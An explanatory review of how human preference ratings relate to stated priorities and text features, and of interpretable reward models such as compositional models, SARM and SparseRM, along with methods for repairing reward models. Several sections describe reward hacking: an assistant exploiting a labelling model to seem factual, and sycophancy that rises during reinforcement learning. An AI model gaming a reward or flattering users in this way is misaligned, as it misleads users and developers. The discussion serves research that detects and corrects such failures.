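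Estimated and reported weights usually match only partly. One possible reason comes from the lens model, which Egon Brunswik devised and Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgment in 1955. People often can't observe the quality they care about, so they infer it from visible cues. A rater who can't check a medical answer might judge its accuracy from its length and the number of figures in it. They could then honestly say they chose it for its accuracy, even though a regression would show a preference for length.

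In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the causes of their own judgments and explain them with plausible theories, which are wrong when the real cause isn't obvious. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts one of their experiments, in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that didn't exist.

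Wu tested whether something similar happens with AI responses. Fifty participants picked the better of two responses. In a fifth of the trials, Wu presented the rejected response as their choice on the next page and asked them to justify it. Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps. On a question about Lucifer's link to the morning star, one participant picked an answer about the planet Venus. After the swap, they called the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, "specific and accurate".

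This was partly a memory test, because the page showed only one response. Some justifications also still fitted the original choice, and the original choices may have been sensible. But raters can evidently write an explanation that describes whatever text they are looking at, so their explanations are weak evidence of what caused their choices.

### What PRISM raters said and what they rewarded

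PRISM allows a much larger comparison because its raters stated their priorities before rating anything. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people. These raters had used sliders to say how important it was for an AI to be factual, safe, helpful, creative and well written, to summarise several viewpoints, and to reflect their own values.

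The researchers measured 12 features of each response with simple text rules. Seven were proxies for the surveyed attributes, and the other five covered things the survey hadn't asked about: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that validate the user, and refusals or disclaimers. Their regression had the form

rating = conversation constant + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₂x₁₂ + model constant + position constant + error

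The conversation constant absorbs whatever the responses to one prompt have in common, including how generous the rater is. The model constant absorbs the general quality of each of the 21 language models.

A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher out of 100, the largest association among the 12 features. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, and refusal language with ratings 2.14 points lower. Beyond the model and position constants, the five unsurveyed features explained 3.6% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and the seven proxies explained 3.1%.

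The researchers then let each proxy's weight depend on how important the rater had said the attribute was, relative to the rater's other priorities:

weight = βₖ + γₖ × stated importance

If raters' priorities guide their ratings, γ should be positive. After each conversation, raters had scored their top-rated response on the same attributes, so the table also shows how closely each proxy followed their perceptions.

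| Text proxy | Surveyed attribute | Weight β | Link to perceived attribute | γ (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few truncations or repetitions | well written | 1.58 | 0.09 | 0.13 (0.26) |
| Phrases like "on the other hand" | several viewpoints | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.10 (0.21) |
| Similarity to rater's self-description | reflects my values | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.02 (0.19) |
| Similarity to the prompt | helpful | 3.69 | 0.01 | 0.69 (0.30) |
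| Numbers and capitalised words | factual | −0.51 | 0.01 | −0.30 (0.28) |
| Varied vocabulary | creative | −0.07 | 0.01 | −0.24 (0.17) |
| Phrases urging caution | safe | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.20 (0.17) |

The average γ was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25), so stated priorities barely predicted the weights on these proxies.

The result changed when the researchers replaced the proxies with the average of how factual, safe and so on *other* raters had found each language model's responses. The average γ was then 0.85 (0.15 to 1.13). Raters who cared relatively more about factuality gave higher ratings to models that other people found factual. The effect is reliable but small compared with the 52-point gap between the best and worst responses in a typical conversation.

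Raters' written feedback was also related to how much they rewarded length. Chen and colleagues used rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers. Someone who had asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations, and never for longer ones, would still reward length, but by roughly 2.5 points, compared with 5.5 for someone who had made no such requests. The association also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations.

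Oddly, requests made in the *same* conversation didn't predict the weight on length. The feedback came after the whole conversation, so some requests may have been about later responses. The rules also found only about a fifth of the requests a human coder would have found, so failing to detect an association isn't strong evidence that there is none.

### Four explanations for the mismatch

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for the weak link between raters' stated priorities and text features. One is that raters don't know what drives their judgments. This can't fully explain the weak link, because raters' priorities did match their ratings when the measure was based on other people's perceptions rather than text features.

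Another possible explanation is that the proxies measured the wrong things, which seems clearly right for some of them. The count of numbers and capitalised words rises as much for a wrong date as for a right one, and it barely followed perceived factuality. But the proxies for good writing and several viewpoints did follow perceptions to some extent, and their γ values were also near zero. The standard errors are too large to rule out a moderate effect, so these two cases give little evidence for or against this explanation.

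Averaging may also partly explain the result. A model's profile combines many people's perceptions, which removes much of the noise, while a text proxy is based on a single response. Chen and colleagues tried an intermediate measure, a weighted mix of all 12 text features fitted to perceptions, and got an average γ of 0.33. However, the mix predicted new perceptions poorly, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.12, so its lower γ may just reflect noise.

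The profiles are also highly correlated, at 0.92 on average. Models that seemed factual usually seemed helpful and well written too. But a general preference for good models can't explain the whole result, because the average γ fell from 0.93 to −0.06 when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute's profile.

What raters want also depends on the request, and a slider setting can't express that dependence. Longer responses gained an extra 1.68 points in conversations about controversial topics, where the penalty for refusal language was smaller.

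The study's results point to mismeasurement and averaging more than to poor self-knowledge, but they don't separate the effects of the first two. They also can't show that concrete questions work better than abstract ones, because the survey had no question about length. A slider for "short answers" might have predicted the weight on length as well as the written requests did.

Raters also scored their reasons for each choice, such as "I chose this response because it was factual". These scores were much more strongly associated with the rater's perception of the same attribute (a standardised association of 0.55) than with the matching text proxy (0.03). But raters scored their reasons and perceptions at the same time, after choosing, so they may have answered similar questions in similar ways.

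### Do written explanations match the learned features?

Movva and colleagues also checked whether the features learned by their autoencoder matched raters' own reasons. They used written explanations that some Community Alignment raters had given for their choices, which the autoencoder had never received. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the four active features. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

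The difference is too large to be due to chance, but a third of explanations matched inactive features, so the judge's standard was fairly loose. If matches are independent, an explanation had about a 21% chance of matching each active feature and a 10% chance of matching each inactive one.

The judge was also instructed to ignore whether a rater liked or disliked a feature. One rater wrote that they loved the idea of an "alternative lifestyle" in a bohemian quarter, which counted as a match for the feature about off-the-beaten-path suggestions. Across the dataset, however, that feature lowers a response's win rate by 7 points. So the check supports the claim that the features describe differences raters notice, but it doesn't validate the signs or sizes of the coefficients.

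A mismatch between the features and raters' stated reasons would be just as hard to interpret. If Nisbett and Wilson were right, raters would often fail to mention what really influenced them, so a feature that nobody mentioned could still affect their choices. A stronger test would be to check whether people who say they like lists later choose lists more often than other raters do.

### When one coefficient hides two groups

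The rater who loved the bohemian quarter may also have different tastes from the majority. Suppose half the raters have a coefficient of +1 for lists and the other half have −1. Lists win 73% of the time in the first group and 27% in the second, so they win 50% overall. The pooled coefficient is then zero, as it would be if nobody cared about lists.

The position paper *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* argues that pooled comparisons can't reveal how large the opposed groups are or what each one prefers, however many comparisons there are. Knowing who made each choice helps, because a rater who picks lists in 15 of 20 pairs is probably not indifferent to them. LMArena's data don't identify voters, so they don't allow this kind of analysis.

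Community Alignment does identify its raters, so Movva and colleagues could fit a random-slopes model, which gives each rater r a separate coefficient:

P(first response preferred) = σ(α + βᵣz + γℓ), with βᵣ ~ Normal(β, τ²)

z is the feature's activation, ℓ is the difference in length, β is the average coefficient across raters, and τ is how much raters' coefficients vary around that average. They estimated a coefficient for each rater, then combined the estimates, allowing for the error in each.

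Raters disagreed most about prose versus lists. The average coefficient for prose was −0.37, meaning that raters preferred lists on average, but the standard deviation across raters (τ) was 0.42, almost twice the next-largest value. Zero is therefore only 0.88 standard deviations above the average, and Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs to lists. An assistant trained on the pooled data would learn to write lists for those raters too.

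The 18% is estimated from the tail of an assumed bell curve, not counted from individual raters, and it includes raters with only a slight preference for prose. By the same calculation, about 9% of raters have a coefficient above 0.2. A rater at 0.2 would choose the more prose-like of two responses 55% of the time if it were one standard deviation more prose-like and the two were otherwise equal. Both percentages of raters could be wrong if raters fall into two camps instead of following a bell curve.

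The model can also show when raters are indifferent to a feature. Emphasising outdoor activities had an average coefficient of −0.02 and a τ of 0.07, so hardly anyone cared much either way. Sustainability had an average of −0.28 and a τ of 0.22, which implies about one rater in ten favoured it.

Some preferences also differed between demographic groups. The coefficient for prose varied with age, gender and education, and the coefficient for sustainability varied with country and politics. But these comparisons used logistic regressions with no terms for individual raters, so a few prolific raters with strong habits could create an apparent group difference.

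PRISM raters also differed in their tastes. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight on length averaged 0.23 standard deviations of a person's ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of raters rate longer responses lower.

It's much harder to say which 9%. When the researchers estimated each person's feature weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations showed that correlations this low are normal with a median of six conversations per person, even if people's tastes differ. The evidence for stable differences therefore depends on the statistical model, and a method with fewer assumptions couldn't rule out that everyone gave length the same weight.

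### How much does personal information help?

Knowing that people differ is only useful for prediction if someone can estimate an individual's preferences well enough. Chen and colleagues started with a pooled model that put 65.8% of response pairs in the order the rater had, then added various kinds of personal information:

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
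|---|---|---|
| Add written requests and praise from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Add the person's liking for particular language models | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Add the person's own feature weights | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Add stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

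Adding the most useful personal information corrected the model's predictions for about 13 pairs in 10,000, while using a better pooled model corrected 111. The figure of 13 is uncertain because the researchers compared 12 sources of information and didn't adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons. Demographics probably lowered accuracy because the model had to estimate many extra coefficients that were mostly noise.

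A larger study, *PRISM-X* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. Chen and colleagues re-recruited 530 PRISM participants two years later and reported that fine-tuning a model on one person's data was only marginally better than using everyone's.

Movva and colleagues had more success with a narrower approach. They fitted a pooled model to the less prolific raters, then gave each prolific rater a personal coefficient for just one feature, prose versus lists. A prior kept that coefficient close to the average unless the rater's choices clearly supported a different value. With 16 conversations per rater, AUC rose by up to 1.1%. With fewer conversations, picking those where the responses differed most in format worked better than picking at random.

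This 1.1% is a change in AUC and the 0.13 points from PRISM is a change in accuracy, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that personalisation works about eight times better with learned features. If the 1.1% means a rise of 0.011 from about 0.69, it corresponds to roughly 0.8 percentage points of accuracy.

The remaining gap has several possible causes. Each rater in the Community Alignment test had made at least 100 choices, which allows a cleaner test than PRISM's short histories. The researchers also picked the feature that raters disagreed about most, in a dataset where format strongly affected choices. Finally, their pooled model used only the learned features and length. The PRISM baseline also included which language model wrote each response, so personal information had less to add.

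Personalising one feature at a time also lets a developer offer users paragraphs instead of lists without learning their politics and telling them what they want to hear. Accuracy doesn't measure this benefit.

### Is there a stable preference to find?

Personal coefficients assume that each rater has a lasting preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many don't, at least on questions about values. They distinguish four kinds of response:

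- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone with no real opinion.
- A *constructed preference* is one the rater forms on the spot, from whatever seems important at that moment.
- A *measurement artifact* comes from a fault in the task, such as a confusing question or a careless reading.
- A *genuine preference* stays fairly stable over time and across different wordings.

Researchers compared the scores PRISM raters gave when they rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 comparisons (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 44 conflicts over exactly the same prompt, response and model, the researchers classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences.

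These percentages describe only the conflicts, and most comparisons showed none. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median rater was inconsistent in 56% of their own comparisons. That fits with the overall 20% only if the more consistent half of the raters supplied nearly two thirds of the comparisons, or if the median leaves out people with no conflicts. The 56% is therefore a poor guide to how often a typical rating is unreliable.

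The greeting's scores may also have varied because PRISM raters scored up to four responses side by side. A rater with perfectly stable preferences between any two responses might give the same greeting 100 next to three broken replies and 10 next to three better ones. Showing people the same pair of responses again would be a fairer test for preference data.

In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Consistent raters gave higher harm scores on average. This may partly be a ceiling effect, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it's an open question whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

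They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. In other cases, raters may answer randomly, which pulls regression coefficients towards zero, or form preferences on the spot, which can produce a sizeable coefficient that changes with the wording or layout of the task.

Raters who understand the task differently are harder to detect, because each can be consistent. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, a random-slopes model will estimate different slopes for them, which look like different tastes. A developer might then personalise the assistant for each of them, when clearer instructions would have made them agree.

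## Can the decomposition serve as a reward model or repair one?

A reward model can be useful even if it misrepresents why raters chose as they did, as long as its scores are sensible. Developers train assistants to score well on it, so its scores must also be sensible for the responses that this training produces. This is a harder test than predicting held-out choices.

### Scoring a single response

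Go and colleagues call their reward model a compositional preference model. They build it in four steps:

1. A labelling model (GPT-3.5 or the smaller Flan-T5-XL) reads a prompt and one response, and scores the response from 1 to 10 on each of 13 features. Each feature gets a separate query, and the response's length serves as a fourteenth feature.
2. The researchers rescale each feature so that its scores in the training data have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
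3. They fit the logistic regression on score differences described earlier, which gives the coefficients.
4. To score a new response, they multiply its rescaled scores by the coefficients and add up the results. A response that is average on every feature gets 0.

One of their examples is a question about the history of the Mona Lisa. The first response correctly credits Leonardo da Vinci, while the second credits a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" in the late 18th century. They publish GPT-3.5's scores for five features:

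| Feature | Coefficient | Correct response | Invented response |
|---|---|---|---|
| helpful | 0.246 | 1.909 | 0.859 |
| enough detail | 0.235 | 1.901 | 1.901 |
| factual | 0.187 | 1.690 | 0.278 |
| readable | 0.184 | 0.880 | 0.239 |
| considers the context | 0.043 | 2.588 | −0.239 |
| Weighted sum | | 1.51 | 0.74 |

On these five features, the correct response would win with probability σ(1.51 − 0.74) ≈ 68%. The ranking is right, but the invented response still scores well above average, and GPT-3.5 rated it slightly more factual than average.

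The coefficients also depend on the labelling model. The rank correlation between the published feature lists for GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 is only about 0.27, although Go and colleagues describe the order as generally consistent, with a few exceptions. With the same raters and dataset, readability has a coefficient of 0.184 using GPT-3.5's scores and −0.120 using Flan-T5's. Most of the features are positively correlated with one another, so the regression can distribute weight among them in many ways.

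### How well did it work in 2023?

Go and colleagues tested their models on hh-rlhf and the Reddit dataset using best-of-n sampling, in which a language model generates n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They don't report how often the models predicted people's held-out choices.

The researchers tested for over-optimisation, which means optimising a score so hard that real quality falls. They treated an existing reward model as the "gold" standard and had it label the training pairs. They then trained new models on those labels, used them to pick the best of n responses, and checked whether the gold score kept rising with the new model's score as n increased. In a separate test, Claude 2 compared the best of 16 responses with a random one.

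| Reward model | Correlation with gold (hh-rlhf / Reddit) | Win rate against a random response (hh-rlhf / Reddit) |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.997 / 0.981 | 81.0% / 67.2% |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 | 0.926 / 0.928 | 74.2% / 58.0% |
| Conventional, Flan-T5 | 0.665 / 0.057 | 58.8% / 56.4% |

The two Flan-T5 rows are the fairest comparison. The near-perfect correlations for GPT-3.5 come from an easier test, which went only up to n = 16, while the tests of the other models went up to n = 256. The gold standard was itself a reward model rather than a person, so the test can't detect flaws that both models share.

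The win rates probably overstate how well the compositional models perform too, because the prompt told Claude 2 to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and all four are among the 13 features.

The decomposition may have added little. On hh-rlhf, a model with only the "helpful" question had a win rate of 70.7%, compared with 74.2% for a model with all 14 features, each with a standard error of about three points. So most of the improvement over the conventional model's 58.8% came from asking a language model for something close to an overall verdict. A conventional reward model trained on a much larger dataset reached 82.9%.

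The stronger result is that two compositional models trained on separate small datasets gave consistent scores once each had more than about 500 pairs. The conventional models were much less consistent, as you'd expect, since they fine-tune three billion parameters while the compositional models fit only 14 coefficients.

These results are from 2023, and a model with 780 million parameters wrote the responses. Some were a single word, such as "angel" in answer to why Lucifer is called the morning star. Picking out the better response is much easier in such a pool than among responses from a current assistant.

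### Reading features inside the reward model

Later designs moved the features inside the reward model. Some, such as ArmoRM, predict ratings for qualities like helpfulness and verbosity from a language model's internal activity, then combine the predictions. Developers need people or models to supply those ratings first. Sparse autoencoders avoid this step because they find features without labels.

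Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call their version SARM. They trained an autoencoder on activity halfway through a Llama 3 model, using the last token of each sentence in a large collection of web text. They then removed the layers above that point and gave each feature one weight:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M

Each z is a feature's activation at the end of the response. For the larger model, M is 65,536, and 192 features can be active at once. The researchers kept the autoencoder's encoder fixed and trained the weights and the layers below it on about 80,000 preference pairs.

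SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, where the model usually has to pick one good response out of four. The closest conventional model in the paper's comparison, Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2, scored 71.8. Most of that lead comes from one of the six categories, which covers questions with several equally correct answers. Without it, the averages are 72.4 and 71.7. SARM did worse on factuality (68.5 against 69.7) and safety (91.3 against 94.2). It can no longer claim the top spot, because a newer Skywork model now leads the benchmark. Still, SARM shows that a reward model can be a plain weighted sum without an obvious loss of accuracy.

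The benchmark doesn't show that the features mean anything, though. When the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell only to 68.4, still above ArmoRM's 66.5.

### Are the feature names right?

GPT-4o named SARM's features after reading texts that activated them. Zhang and colleagues don't report a test of the names on new texts, such as the one that Movva and colleagues ran on 300 pairs per feature. Some of the published examples fit poorly:

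- "Ethical considerations" is active on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask."
- "Derogatory and offensive" is active on advice to live frugally and use aliases.
- The same sentence about reusable code appears under both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice".

The researchers acknowledge that some features may have unclear meanings.

They also increased the weight of the feature most closely linked to safety. The scores of good responses to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed. This is better evidence of what the feature detects than its name is, because it shows where the feature is active. But a feature that detected only the standard wording of a refusal would probably pass the same test, and it would reward an assistant for using that wording even when a request was harmless.

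*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders that other researchers had already trained. It finds the 128 features that are active more often on preferred responses and the 128 that are active more often on rejected ones. It then measures how far the language model's internal activity points in the direction of each of these 256 features, and a small neural network turns the measurements into a score. The language model needs no further training, so SparseRM trains less than 1% of the parameters a conventional reward model would.

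| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| All internal activity | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions did nearly as well as the selected ones, so high accuracy is again weak evidence for the features. The small network also mixes its inputs, so no feature has a single coefficient to inspect. Liu and colleagues used both SparseRM and the version that takes all internal activity to filter training data for an assistant. SparseRM did better by 0.3 to 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error for a test of 1,000 pairs. SparseRM looks like a good way to build a reward model with few resources, but its accuracy doesn't make the model interpretable.

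### Changing the labels

A developer can also keep the conventional reward model and use the features to repair its training data. Movva and colleagues tried this on LMArena, after using an autoencoder to find that voters there tend to reject refusals. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of the pairs that most strongly activated the refusal feature, then fine-tuned a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B on the edited data.

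Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the original model had learned to prefer unsafe responses, and the repair reversed that preference. Scores on other abilities, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

The repaired model is still far from safe, since SARM and the Skywork model both score above 90% on the same part of the benchmark. A reward model that simply gave all refusals higher scores might also improve on this part, so a developer should separately check how it scores responses to harmless requests. Deleting the 1,000 pairs instead of reversing them would have shown how much of the gain came from removing bad examples and how much from adding good ones.

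Many of these voters probably did prefer the unsafe response, so reversing their labels also means overruling them rather than correcting a mistake. That's reasonable for an assistant used by the public, but the data no longer record what voters wanted.

Reversing the labels also changes leaderboards. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the models' Elo ratings after the reversal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A 112-point lead over another model corresponds to an expected win rate of about 66%. Sixteen of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

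### Removing a direction from the reward model

If the reward model already exists, retraining may be unnecessary. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit its internal activity with a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. To find a direction for length, they collect concise and verbose versions of correct answers, average the model's internal activity for each group, and subtract one average from the other. They then remove that direction before the model computes its score:

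h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the response, p is the direction (scaled to length 1), and α is how much of h's component along p to remove. If h is (3, 4), p is (1, 0) and α is 1, the result is (0, 4), because the whole component along p is removed.

Removing the corresponding direction worked fairly well for length, expressions of uncertainty, and the position of an answer in a list. Before the edit, all five reward models tested preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer preceded by "I'm not entirely sure", and the edit reduced that preference. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to school maths problems, removing the length direction cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. At worst, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

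Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. In a separate test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether the level the reward model scored highest matched its accuracy. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the two from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for sycophancy. They used only questions that the model answered correctly on its own, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

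### Testing explanations by editing responses

Repairing a reward model depends on correctly diagnosing what is wrong with it. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another, and they test each explanation by editing the responses. If the explanation is "uses friendly conversational framing", a second language model adds friendly framing to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. The researchers then train the explainer to prefer explanations that passed to ones that failed.

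The best explainer's claims passed the edit tests in both directions 48.4% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o without this training. Some failures may come from the editing, since rewriting a response can change more than intended. Testing in both directions helps with this, because an editor that improved every response would fail the second test.

A pass shows what changes the *reward model's* score, not why the raters chose as they did.

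He and colleagues then used the explanations for repair. From 50 pairs scored by one reward model, they identified six suspicious habits, including padding, polished wording and restating the user's question. GPT-4o wrote these habits into rejected responses, and the researchers fine-tuned three reward models to keep preferring the better response. They also fine-tuned each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data, which is the right comparison. The table shows average scores on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to such tricks:

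| Reward model | Original | Ordinary data | Edited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data produced 60% to 71% of each improvement, so the explanations added between 0.4 and 3.1 points. The explanations helped more on a second test, JudgeBiasBench, where the edited data beat ordinary data by 5.3, 4.4 and 0.3 points. Sycophancy was again hard to correct, and the Skywork model's score in that category fell from 79.5 to 77.1.

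This kind of repair could also overcorrect. The edits add padding only to rejected responses, so a reward model can learn to penalize padding instead of ignoring it. Fein and colleagues found a similar problem with length. Developers had curated the training data of newer reward models to remove a preference for long responses, and some of these models now choose a concise wrong answer over a verbose correct one. Adding padding to both responses in some pairs might reduce this risk.

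### Does a coefficient predict what training produces?

Matching the user's beliefs ranked first in the 2023 regression, so an assistant trained on such preferences might become more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested this by using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of N responses, and by measuring sycophancy at several points during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

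Picking the best of N responses reduced answer sycophancy (changing an answer to fit the user's belief) and mimicry sycophancy (repeating a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet). But mimicry sycophancy rose during reinforcement learning, as did feedback sycophancy (praising a text more because the user likes it).

In the first test, Sharma and colleagues compared the reward model with a less sycophantic version, which they made by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation. The ordinary version consistently picked more sycophantic responses than the modified one, even where it reduced sycophancy overall.

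A coefficient can give the wrong forecast because optimisation acts on the whole score. If the features and the score follow bell curves, picking the best of n responses changes a feature's average by

covariance of the feature with the score / standard deviation of the score × eₙ

where eₙ is how far the best of n random draws from a standard bell curve lies above the average, about 1.77 for n = 16. Suppose agreement has a coefficient of 0.24, and truthfulness, relevance and rigour have 0.16 each, with all four features on the same scale. The user is wrong, so responses that agree tend to be worse on the other three, with a correlation of −0.6. The covariance of agreement with the score is then

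0.24 − 3 × 0.16 × 0.6 = −0.048

If the other three features have correlations of 0.5 with each other, the score's standard deviation is 0.27. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses then lowers agreement by about 0.3 standard deviations, even though agreement has the largest coefficient. When the user is right, agreement probably correlates positively with the other features and selection raises it.

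The optimiser matters as well. Best-of-n sampling can only pick from what the starting model writes. If the model produces a certain kind of flattery once in 10,000 responses, that flattery will appear among 16 candidates for only about one prompt in 625. Reinforcement learning can make the flattery more likely each time it gets a high score, until it becomes the usual response. It can also spread behaviour learned on one kind of prompt to another.

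The starting model also matters. If it repeats the user's mistake in 95% of its responses, all 16 candidates will repeat the mistake for about 44% of prompts, and no reward model can pick a better one. A behaviour that common also has little room to increase. The regression covered only the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, while Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model on a broader mixture of data.

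A more direct way to forecast is to run best-of-n sampling and track each feature's average as n grows, as Go and colleagues did for their compositional models. This accounts for the starting model and the correlations between features, though it still can't show what reinforcement learning would do.

### What does readability cost?

The loss of accuracy depends on the method. The 32 features that Movva and colleagues learned from embeddings kept only about two thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing, which is a large loss for a model that scores every training response. SARM lost little or nothing on its benchmark, but nobody has shown that its 65,536 features have accurate names. Compositional models have the clearest features, since people wrote the questions, but they need 13 queries per response, so scoring a million responses during training would take 13 million queries.

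Their larger problem is that the short formula is only a small part of the model. Go and colleagues argue that a few meaningful features leave less room for exploitation. This is true of the 14 coefficients, but an assistant can also exploit the labelling model that supplies the scores. Raising the factuality score by one standard deviation adds 0.187 to the total, whether the response became more accurate or only looked more accurate to GPT-3.5. The invented history of the Mona Lisa already scored above average without any training, and an assistant trained on these scores could learn to write such answers more convincingly. The published tests stop at the best of 16 responses for GPT-3.5, so they provide little evidence about that danger.

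A readable score makes this kind of exploitation easier to detect. During training, a developer could score the same features with a second labelling model that isn't used to train the assistant. If the first model's factuality scores kept rising while the second's stayed flat, the assistant would probably be exploiting the first. Both models could miss the same errors, though, so someone would still need to check a sample of the highest-scoring responses against reliable sources.
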